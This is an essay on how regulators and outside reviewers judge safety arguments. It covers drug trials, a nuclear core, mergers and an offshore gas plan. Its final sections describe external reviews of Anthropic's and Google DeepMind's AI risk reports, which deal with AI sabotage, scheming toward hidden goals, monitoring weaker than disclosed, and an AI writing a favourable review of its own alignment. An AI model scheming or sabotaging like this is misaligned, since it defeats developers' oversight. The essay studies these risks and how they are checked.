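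Other aspects of the evidence improved. The median trial grew from 277 patients to 467, and from 11 weeks to 24. Some of the apparent decline in rigour also came from a change in the mix of drugs. By 2015–2017, 64% of new drugs went through special programmes for serious conditions or unmet needs, up from 35%, and more new drugs treated cancer or rare diseases, for which a second trial can be impractical or unethical. Outside those programmes, 96% of trials in the first period and 98% in the last assigned patients to treatments at random.

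The number of trials supporting each new drug has continued to fall. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of new drugs approved in 2016 had three or more supporting trials, whereas 69% of those approved in 2024 had only one. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier series, because the study also counted some closely related trials. Narayan and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether policy changes caused the trend.

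In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would by default accept one sound trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as laboratory findings about how the drug works. The law had allowed approval on this basis since 1997. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad was another senior official there.

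They acknowledge the statistical case for two trials. A trial of a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of favouring it by luck, and the chance that two trials both do so is about 0.06%. But a second trial can also fail by bad luck. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which half work, and a trial has a 90% chance of recognising a drug that works:

| | Useless drugs that pass | Working drugs that pass |
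|---|---|---|
| One trial | 12 or 13 | 450 |
| Two trials, both successful | Fewer than 1 | 405 |

The second trial keeps out about 12 useless drugs, but it also keeps out 45 good ones, at least until someone tests them again. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the useless drugs do and how many of them the confirmatory evidence would have caught. Prasad and Makary argue that biologists now understand drugs well enough for such evidence to replace much of what a second trial provides. They also say that reviewers could examine a single trial more closely, that companies would save $30 million to $150 million per trial, and that the FDA could still demand a second trial where the first was weak or the drug's mechanism unclear.

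Critics mostly attacked how the FDA had made the decision. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked what data it was based on and whether the FDA had consulted anyone. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the approach reasonable and noted that over half of approvals already rested on one trial with supporting evidence. But he wanted far more detail than a short article could give. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the FDA's work on cancer drugs, said the change and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving.

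The FDA gave some of the detail later, in revised draft guidance issued on 24 June, and took comments until 22 September, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. That month, leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". The European agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only when the results are exceptionally compelling.

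### Cracks in a reactor core

Each of the two reactors at Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in Scotland, had a core of about 3,000 graphite bricks. The bricks form the channels that hold the fuel and the control rods, which shut the reactor down. They crack as they age, and nobody can replace them. The main worry is that an earthquake could distort a badly cracked core and stop the control rods from dropping into place.

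The operator, EDF, had a safety case that allowed up to 350 cracks in a core. After inspecting one of the reactors in 2018, EDF estimated that the core had about 370. EDF kept the reactor shut and asked for a new limit of 700.

The limit of 350 marked how much cracking EDF had so far shown to be tolerable, not the point at which the core became dangerous. Doubling the limit after the reactor had exceeded it looks like a clear case of slipping standards, but better evidence could justify a higher number. EDF inspected more of the bricks, modelled how a cracked core would move in a severe earthquake, and tested a scale model on a shaking table. Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, concluded that the new evidence justified further operation.

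The reactor stayed shut for more than two years before the regulator let it restart in August 2020, and then for only about six months before another inspection. EDF closed the station in January 2022, earlier than it had planned. EDF still produced nearly all the evidence and had a great deal of money at stake, as operators do in almost every safety case, so the outcome depended on how well the regulator's specialists could challenge EDF's models.

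### Drift or learning?

A regulator that never changed its standards would ignore everything it learned. Three questions help to distinguish learning from drift:

- *Was the change announced?* If so, people outside the agency can object to it, and somebody has to defend it.
- *Was there new evidence?* It should bear on the risk itself. A long run without accidents is weak evidence when accidents are rare, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying showed.
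- *Could it have gone the other way?* Some possible result should have led the reviewer to keep the old standard or tighten it.

| Change | Announced? | New evidence? | Could it have gone the other way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal hips, up to the ASR XL | No, because each device claimed to be equivalent to earlier ones | No clinical study of the new combination | The FDA could refuse one device, but nobody was reviewing the whole chain |
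| Fewer challenges to mid-range mergers, up to 2011 | Only in 2010, after practice had changed | Better economic methods, but disputed evidence on results | Yes, and the agencies restored the old thresholds in 2023 |
| One drug trial as the default, 2026 | Yes, though practice had already moved | Advances in biology, but no comparison of drugs approved on one trial and on two | Partly, since the FDA can demand a second trial, but it asked for comments only after announcing the default |
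| Crack limit at Hunterston B | Yes | Inspections, models and physical tests | Yes, since the reactor would have stayed shut |

The drug policy is harder to classify than the hip, which is the clearest case of drift, or Hunterston B, which is the clearest case of learning. The FDA could make the policy easier to classify by publishing how often drugs approved on one trial later prove ineffective or unsafe, compared with similar drugs approved on two, and by stating in advance what difference would make it return to the old default. AI companies that revise the thresholds in their safety policies could make a similar commitment.

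The answers concern how a standard changed, and a regulator can follow a good process and still arrive at a bad standard. An unannounced change can also be sensible, as when experienced reviewers quietly stop asking for a test because it has never found anything. But they should be able to produce the record of the test's results, and a colleague who disagrees should be able to see it.

A regulator could also test for drift directly by taking some files from ten years ago, removing the dates and outcomes, and mixing them in with its reviewers' current work. If reviewers accept arguments that their predecessors refused, they should explain why. If the reason is new knowledge, they should be able to name the evidence. The method would work poorly for files that reveal their age, such as a submission for an obsolete device, but many safety cases describe equipment that operators have used for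 decades.

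## Who can challenge the reviewer's decision?

A company that is refused knows what it has lost and usually has a right to appeal. The people whom a wrong acceptance would harm are less able to challenge it. Someone who will need a new hip in three years doesn't know that the FDA cleared a poor implant today, and might have no right to sue even if they did. A reviewer who dislikes being overturned therefore has a reason to accept.

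### Why appeals favour acceptance

In *Patent Inflation*, Masur (2011) analyzed this problem for US patents. An applicant refused by the patent office can appeal to the Federal Circuit, a specialist court, but when Masur wrote, nobody could appeal to it against a grant. The court had reversed the office in about 15% of direct appeals since 1982. At that rate, if the office refuses 100 doubtful applications and half the applicants appeal, it can expect to be reversed seven or eight times, whereas it would face no reversals if it granted them all.

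Masur argues that this also loosens the law. If the office grants anything plausible, the refusals that reach the court mostly concern inventions beyond the current limits of what is patentable. Judges disagree, so a generous panel occasionally allows one of these patents and sets a precedent. The office then relaxes its own standard to stay clear of the new limit, and later appeals concern inventions beyond that limit, so standards can drift even if nobody wants them to.

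According to Masur's reply, *Inflation Indicators*, the legal scholar Arti Rai objected that the patent office had repeatedly rejected software and gene patents. An office trying to avoid reversal would have granted them. But the court overturned such rejections and expanded the law in the process, so this history supports Masur's account of the court better than his account of the office.

Since 2012, outsiders have had new ways to ask a tribunal within the patent office to cancel a patent, though in 2025 the office began turning away many more of these requests. A right to challenge also has little effect if few people use it. If outsiders contested only two of the 100 doubtful grants and won half the time, the office could expect to lose one case if it granted everything and seven or eight if it refused everything. US merger review favours acceptance even more directly, because an agency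 needs a court's agreement to stop a deal but not to allow it.

### The European Commission's three defeats

Companies can sue if the European Commission prohibits their merger. Levy reports in *Mario Monti's Legacy in EC Merger Control* that the Commission prohibited eight mergers between 1999 and 2001. In 2002, the EU's Court of First Instance overturned three of these prohibitions within five months. A prohibition is a written argument, and the judges found the arguments in these three inadequate.

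The first case concerned Airtours, a British tour operator that wanted to buy its rival First Choice. The Commission had predicted that the three large operators left after the merger would each offer fewer holidays to keep prices up, without agreeing to do so. The court held that this could last only if the operators could see what the others were doing and punish any that offered more, and if smaller rivals and customers could not disrupt this. The Commission hadn't shown that these conditions were met. For one of its claims about demand, it had relied on a one-page extract from a market study and misread it.

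In the second case, Schneider, a French maker of electrical equipment, had bought its competitor Legrand. The court found that the Commission had drawn conclusions about some national markets from evidence about others. The Commission had also failed to explain one of its objections clearly before the decision, so Schneider had no fair chance to answer it.

The third was Tetra Laval, the world leader in drinks cartons, which had bought Sidel, a maker of equipment for plastic bottles. The two companies mostly sold different things, but the Commission feared that Tetra would use its power over carton customers to make them buy Sidel's machines too. The court thought the evidence for this forecast was too weak. The Commission appealed and lost in February 2005, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission loses appeal for annulment of Court of First Instance ruling* (2005).

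The appeal judgment set out how closely judges should examine such a decision. The Commission has some discretion in economic matters, but according to Mondaq, a legal news site, the judges must still check:

- whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent";
- whether the Commission considered all the information it needed;
- whether that information can support its conclusions.

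These checks correspond to three of the four tasks of review: checking facts, completeness and inferences. The fourth, deciding, stays with the Commission. The judges also wanted especially good evidence where a forecast depends on a long chain of causes. For example, if harm requires four independent events, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all four happen is only 41%.

Winning in court didn't always save the deal. Airtours won almost three years after the prohibition and never bought First Choice. Schneider also won, but sold Legrand. Tetra kept Sidel. After the judgment, the Commission re-examined that merger and cleared it in January 2003, subject to conditions (European Commission, 2004).

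### Arguing against the case team

The Commission announced reforms in December 2002. Businesses had long complained that lawyers rather than economists made the key merger decisions, according to the Centre for European Reform's *A credible competition process*. The Commission therefore created the post of chief competition economist. Lars-Hendrik Röller, a professor in Berlin, started in September 2003 with a staff of about ten, The Lawyer's *Marriage vows* reported.

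The Commission also set up a panel, often called a "devil's advocate" panel, for every in-depth investigation. Its members are experienced officials from outside the case team who challenge the team's conclusions at key points in the inquiry. Companies sue only over refusals, but a panel can challenge a draft approval as easily as a draft prohibition, so it can help correct the bias that appeals create. However, panel members are colleagues of the case team and depend largely on the team's file. They also never see mergers that the Commission clears after its initial review.

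The Commission prohibited only one merger between 2002 and 2006, as Masur's theory would predict for a reviewer that had just lost three times in court. But the merger boom of the late 1990s had ended, and companies may have proposed fewer bad deals or offered better concessions. The earlier prohibitions had also been poorly argued, so some of the decline in prohibitions may have been an improvement.

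Outsiders can challenge the Commission's approvals too. Impala, an association of independent music companies, sued over the approval of a joint venture between the record businesses of Sony and Bertelsmann, and the Court of First Instance annulled the approval in 2006. The Court of Justice set that ruling aside two years later (Brandenburger, Janssens and Aitken, 2008, *Bertelsmann and Sony Judgment*). It held that the Commission must meet the same standard of proof whether it approves a merger or prohibits it (*Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 10 July 2008*, 2008). EU law therefore treats approvals and prohibitions fairly equally on paper, but in practice an outsider needs to be organised and rich enough to pay for years of litigation.

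### How a Tiwi elder overturned an acceptance

In Australia, an outsider did overturn an acceptance. The oil and gas company Santos wanted to drill up to eight wells in its Barossa gas field, about 138 kilometres north of the Tiwi Islands. It needed NOPSEMA to accept an *environment plan*, a written argument separate from the safety case. The plan had to show, among other things, that Santos would reduce environmental risks to ALARP and had consulted everyone whose "functions, interests or activities" the drilling might affect.

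Dennis Tipakalippa, an elder of the Munupi clan, said that Santos hadn't consulted him or the islands' other traditional owners. They have spiritual ties to the surrounding sea, and hunt and fish there, and Santos's own plan described these ties at length. Santos had emailed an information package to the Tiwi Land Council, which represents the islanders, but hadn't approached the clans. NOPSEMA asked Santos for more information about its consultation, then accepted the third version of the plan in March 2022.

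The law required NOPSEMA to be "reasonably satisfied" that the plan met the criteria. In his summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Tipakalippa v National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (No 2)* (2022), the trial judge stressed that Tipakalippa had to show that NOPSEMA had not proceeded reasonably and with a correct understanding of the regulations, not just that its conclusion was wrong. The judge found that NOPSEMA had not properly assessed whether Santos had consulted everyone it had to, and had ignored relevant material in the plan. In September 2022 he set aside NOPSEMA's acceptance of the plan, and Santos had to stop drilling.

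Santos appealed with NOPSEMA's support, so Tipakalippa faced both the author and the reviewer. In *Santos NA Barossa Pty Ltd v Tipakalippa* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia's appeal judges reached the same result by a simpler route. They held that "interests" include traditional connections to the sea, even where these give no property rights. Santos had misread the law and NOPSEMA's official had accepted the misreading, so the official could not have been lawfully satisfied. The judges rejected the complaint that consulting people with such connections was unworkable, since a properly announced meeting might be enough.

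Neither court decided whether the drilling was safe for the environment. Tipakalippa's case was unusually suitable for a court because it depended on the meaning of one phrase in the regulations. Someone who thought Santos had underestimated the size of a possible oil spill would have had a much harder case, because NOPSEMA would only have needed a rational basis for accepting the estimate. The European merger judges looked more closely at the evidence.

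### What changed after the ruling

NOPSEMA acknowledged in *Outcome of Santos Barossa court hearing* (2022) that the ruling affected every environment plan it was assessing or had yet to receive. For the Barossa plan, NOPSEMA asked for more information three times and formally told Santos once that it wasn't satisfied. Santos resubmitted the plan five times. NOPSEMA accepted it in December 2023 and published its reasons in the 63-page *Acceptance of Barossa Development Drilling and Completions Environment Plan* (2024). The official who signed the reasons had also accepted the plan in 2022.

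According to NOPSEMA's *Barossa Development Drilling and Completions*, the work ran from January 2024 to November 2025. The lawsuit therefore delayed the wells but didn't stop them. It also improved the argument, because the final plan described the islanders' cultural ties in more detail and assessed how drilling might affect them. OE Digital's *Australian Court Lets Santos Build Barossa Pipeline* (2024) reported that another islander, Simon Munkara, later tried to make Santos reassess the project's pipeline and lost in January 2024.

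Australian Energy Producers, the industry's lobby group, asked the government in *Clarifying Consultation Requirements for Offshore Approvals* (2024) to limit consultation and to make clear that third parties couldn't ask a court to enforce the offshore rules. The government proposed amendments in 2024 but withdrew them after environmental and Indigenous groups objected. Three months later, the resources minister was still promising to change the consultation rules (Jervis-Bardy, *Offshore gas*).

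A 2025 law lets the environment minister exempt activities that NOPSEMA approves from separate approval under national environmental law. In *The special fossil fuel industry carve out*, Howey (2026) argues that the resources minister could then weaken the consultation rules. Howey runs an environmental group that opposes the change. In February 2026, Howey noted that the change had not yet taken effect.

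Other outsiders have won similar cases. In October 2026, Australia's High Court ruled for a community group that had challenged the expansion of a coal mine. *Australia's High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the approval had not adequately considered the emissions from burning the coal overseas. Such a victory may be temporary. *Jackdaw Gas Field Gets Greenlight After Emissions Challenge* (Law360) reports that British ministers approved the North Sea gas field again after a court had quashed an earlier approval.

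### Experts who advise in public

An advisory committee can challenge a reviewer before the decision. The FDA's committees consist mainly of outside experts, who question the company and the FDA's staff at a public meeting and then usually vote. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote, but if it overrules the experts, the public can see that it did.

In November 2020, an FDA advisory committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. One of the drug's two main trials had succeeded and the other had failed. Ten members voted that the successful trial could not serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain, and nobody voted in favour. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three committee members resigned in protest. The agency reasoned that the drug reduced deposits of amyloid protein in the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help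 patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared committee votes with FDA decisions from 2010 to 2021. The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported and 33% of those they opposed. It therefore went against negative votes much more often than positive ones, as the appeal asymmetry would suggest. But a company can submit better evidence after a negative vote, so some of the later approvals may not have been disagreements.

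A committee is a weaker check than a court because the FDA generally decides whether to convene it and what to ask it. But its members can discuss whether the evidence is convincing, whereas a judge usually has to decide whether the agency acted lawfully.

### What can outsiders read?

Tipakalippa could point to passages in Santos's plan because NOPSEMA had published it. Regimes differ widely in whether they publish the author's argument and the reviewer's reasons:

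| Document | The author's argument | The reviewer's reasons for accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore safety case, Britain and Australia | Not routinely public | Not routinely public |
| Australian offshore environment plan | Public, without sensitive information | Public in some cases, including Barossa |
| US 510(k) submission | A public summary, or a promise to supply safety information on request | Usually only a short clearance letter |
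| European file on an implant or other highest-risk device | A public summary of safety and clinical performance | The notified body's full report stays confidential |
| EU merger | Confidential filing | Public decision, without business secrets |
| US merger | Confidential filing | Usually none if the agency doesn't sue |

The public can therefore read more about an offshore platform's risk to the sea than about its risk to the crew. One reason for keeping safety cases private is that a saboteur can use them to find where a platform is weakest. Another is to protect companies' commercial secrets. AI developers give similar reasons for redacting outside reviews of their risk reports.

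Summaries helped researchers trace the ancestry of metal hips and surgical meshes. But the researchers couldn't check whether reviewers had compared the devices properly, because the summaries often leave out the data.

A reviewer's published reasons can reveal mistakes in the review itself. A reader of a safety case can see that the operator overlooked an explosion, but only the reviewer's reasons would show whether the reviewer noticed and why they accepted the case anyway. Reasons are most useful if they are published while someone can still act on them. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 October 2001* (2004), which prohibited the Tetra merger, appeared in the EU's Official Journal more than a year after the court had annulled it.

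Readers also need a way to respond. The Environmental Defenders Office (EDO), the legal group that represented Tipakalippa, explains in *Exploration Permits* (2026) that under Australian rules the company initially decides whom to consult. People it leaves out can write to the company and NOPSEMA to ask to be included. EDO's *Decommissioning* (2026) notes that the general public has no legal right to comment on plans to dismantle old platforms and pipelines. Anyone may send in an objection, but neither NOPSEMA nor the company has to answer it.

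## Who judges AI companies' risk analyses today?

A company that has trained a powerful AI model usually decides whether its own risk analysis is good enough to justify releasing the model. No official has to accept the analysis first, whereas HSE must accept an offshore safety case. Outsiders review some of these analyses, but mostly at the company's invitation, and often when the model is already in use.

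Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. The report describes the exercise as practice for requirements that the company's own safety policy might later impose. Four people wrote it, and two of their colleagues reviewed it, as did METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic set the standard, wrote the argument, supplied one of the two reviews and made the decision.

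### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most force. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms such as a major accident or attack. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, sets out one way to comply. Under the code, a developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, judges whether its model meets them, and sends its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office, normally before release. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

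The AI Office doesn't have to approve the analysis, so a developer who hears nothing can go ahead. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This resembles British regulation of onshore chemical plants, where an authority reads the safety report without formally accepting it and can prohibit operation later. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only if it has a serious and substantiated concern about the risk itself, and a poorly argued analysis may not be enough to establish one.

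California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. California can therefore punish a company for misstating facts or breaking its own framework, but no official can reject an analysis for poor reasoning if its facts are true.

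New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed the ban, so New York also won't have to decide whether a developer's argument for releasing a model is good enough.

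If the law makes a company follow its own policy, the company has a reason to promise little. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained in October 2026 that the company had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its main safety policy and had nothing binding about models used internally. He also objected that the main policy no longer commits Anthropic to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. A promise made before anyone understands the technology may turn out to require the wrong thing, but a more flexible policy also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company broke it.

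### METR's first two reviews

In its October 2025 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe by sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models took on their own. METR reviewed the report with access to much more than the published text. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full and redacted drafts, a draft of its internal review and written answers to questions, and METR interviewed staff. METR agreed with the overall assessment.

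In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model. It read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR 2026). It agreed with the conclusion again but found weaknesses in the reasoning. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, so METR reviewed both versions and published an account of how its opinion had changed.

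This exchange worked somewhat like HSE's correspondence with an offshore operator, except that customers were already using Opus 4.6.

### The right conclusion on inadequate evidence

In its next review, in May 2026, METR distinguished the quality of an argument from the truth of its conclusion. The review covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about models that could automate research and development. Such models might, for example, speed up work on weapons or on AI itself so much that society could not respond in time. Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe in this way was very low, and cited a survey of how its staff used the model.

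METR found several faults:

- The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and the way it framed them could have skewed the answers. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give accurate answers to surveys of this kind.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of thousands this would hardly matter, but in a small one the missing person could have been the only one to disagree.
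- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it automated all of it.

The last fault would remain even if the survey were perfect. Every researcher could correctly report that the model can't replace them and still be finishing twice as many experiments with its help, and that speedup could be dangerous in itself.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on that evidence. It agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model. There had also been no public reports of the model automating any important field of research since its release.

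The lack of public reports is better evidence than the Nimrod's 30 years of flying. A rare fire may not happen for decades, but if a widely used model could do research without people, somebody would probably have noticed within months. However, this evidence exists only because Anthropic released the model, so it couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to release it.

An HSE decision maker who thought this badly of a safety case could refuse it, even if they believed the platform was probably safe. METR could only publish its opinion and suggest better surveys and other evidence. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, which METR took into account in an updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

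### New thresholds and a review by Claude

Anthropic published its next risk report, which ran to 186 pages, in August 2026. In it, the company raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse, which it hadn't noticed earlier. A reviewer who read only the previous report therefore could not have found the gap.

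Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to the company's safety policy, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote the old thresholds, replaced them and then judged its own models by the new ones, whereas an offshore operator can argue that it meets the ALARP test but can't change the test. Companies may have good reasons to change a threshold, and Anthropic announced these changes, so outsiders could object to them.

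In about two pages of the report, Claude itself reviews the misalignment section. An AI reviewer costs little and may catch contradictions that tired human readers miss, so any fault it finds is worth checking. Readers learn much less from a favourable verdict, because a model with hidden bad intentions could write the same approval as a harmless one, and a harmless model might share the blind spots of the people who trained it.

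METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October, with less access than it had a year earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

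Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, a reason that gets weaker as models become more capable, and less on the company's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

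Examples that Anthropic redacted from the public version of its risk report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been more reassured than METR was.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six got company equipment and desks. It also cites Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well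 as access.

Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. It wanted evaluators to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. Under the new terms, the company can't veto METR's findings (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can still require some redactions. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

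METR had been working at Anthropic since August. Over eleven weeks, it used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But it still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

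The results appeared on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. To check the estimate, it repeated the calculation with different assumptions and got figures from 1.1 to 2.9, with a figure of 1.4 when it included other developers' models. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

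Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind these figures. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

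METR's access let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

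Anthropic's statement was accurate on that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two. But readers might have assumed a number well below two, such as 1.3 or 1.5, and they had no way to learn how close to two it was or how unsure the company was about it. A reviewer with only the public report would have found nothing to object to.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its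 overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The announcement came five days after METR's review, but this doesn't show that the review prompted it.

### Is METR independent enough?

Some critics don't think METR can do the job Amodei described. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with "No", for four reasons:

- *Social ties.* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.
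- *Staff.* METR has about 35 employees, and Gyges thinks only a small fraction of them evaluate models. Anthropic has thousands.
- *Money.* METR accepts no payment from AI companies but takes free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had funded the programme.
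- *Authority.* Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't send its regulator away.

The point about money is the weakest. Gyges suspects that RAND received its grant on the understanding that some of it would reach METR, but admits to having no proof. The tokens deserve more attention, because METR acknowledges using tokens from several companies for its research and engineering. An evaluator that needs a company's models for its everyday work has something to lose if the relationship ends, even if it takes no money from the company. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who depend on the company financially or operationally. METR needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company, so it's hard to see how METR could be fully operationally independent.

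The November assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time. That may be enough to investigate one question, such as how fast research is speeding up, but it is far too little to check everything in a 186-page report, let alone what thousands of employees do between reports.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published new terms that removed the company's veto. The objection about authority still stands, because although METR now has more freedom to publish, it can't make Anthropic delay a model or rewrite an argument. METR also lacked this power when it studied risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. In that pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could withdraw without the public finding out. This probably made companies more willing to join, but it also allowed those with the most to hide to leave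 unnoticed.

METR has called the evidence in one report inadequate and another report far from adequate, and has pointed out a figure that Anthropic presented in a flattering way. Yet in all five reviews from October 2025 to November 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. The risk may well have been low each time, but the record would look the same if METR were willing to criticise an argument but reluctant to reject its conclusion. Nobody will be able to tell which explanation is right until METR reviews a model that is actually dangerous.

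Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify. She says outside investigators should therefore produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then form their own views, and notice if an evaluator was incompetent or too friendly to the company. Cotra accepts that trade secrets will require some redactions.

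By this standard, the November assessment partly failed, because readers had to trust METR's judgement of evidence they couldn't see. This problem is likely to persist, because Cotra wants rival companies to learn from each other's published evidence, which safety standards depend on, while Anthropic redacts evidence to keep rivals from learning how to go faster. Rivals could use some of the same data, such as how much research a company's models now do, for both purposes.

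### Reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case from outside

Another team reviewed an AI company's argument with hardly any help from the company. In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model could do this only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and sufficiently aware of its own situation. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked both abilities.

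Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the review, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before they started, and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the argument as unusually clear and its tests as thoughtful, but lists many things that the reviewers needed to know and couldn't find:

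| Subject | What the safety case left unclear | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether DeepMind used it to decide on releasing the model, or wrote it only as research | A release decision needs stronger evidence than a research exercise |
| Scope | Whether it covered harm from honest mistakes, or from people misusing a scheming model | A model could pass the test for scheming and still be dangerous |
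| "Severe harm" | What counted as severe | The reviewers had to pick their own definition, such as losses above $1 billion |
| The system | Whether the claim covered only the model, or also its tools and long-term memory | A model with tools can do more than a model without them |
| "Internal deployment" | Whether this meant part of the company or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees | Wider use gives a faulty model more ways to do damage |
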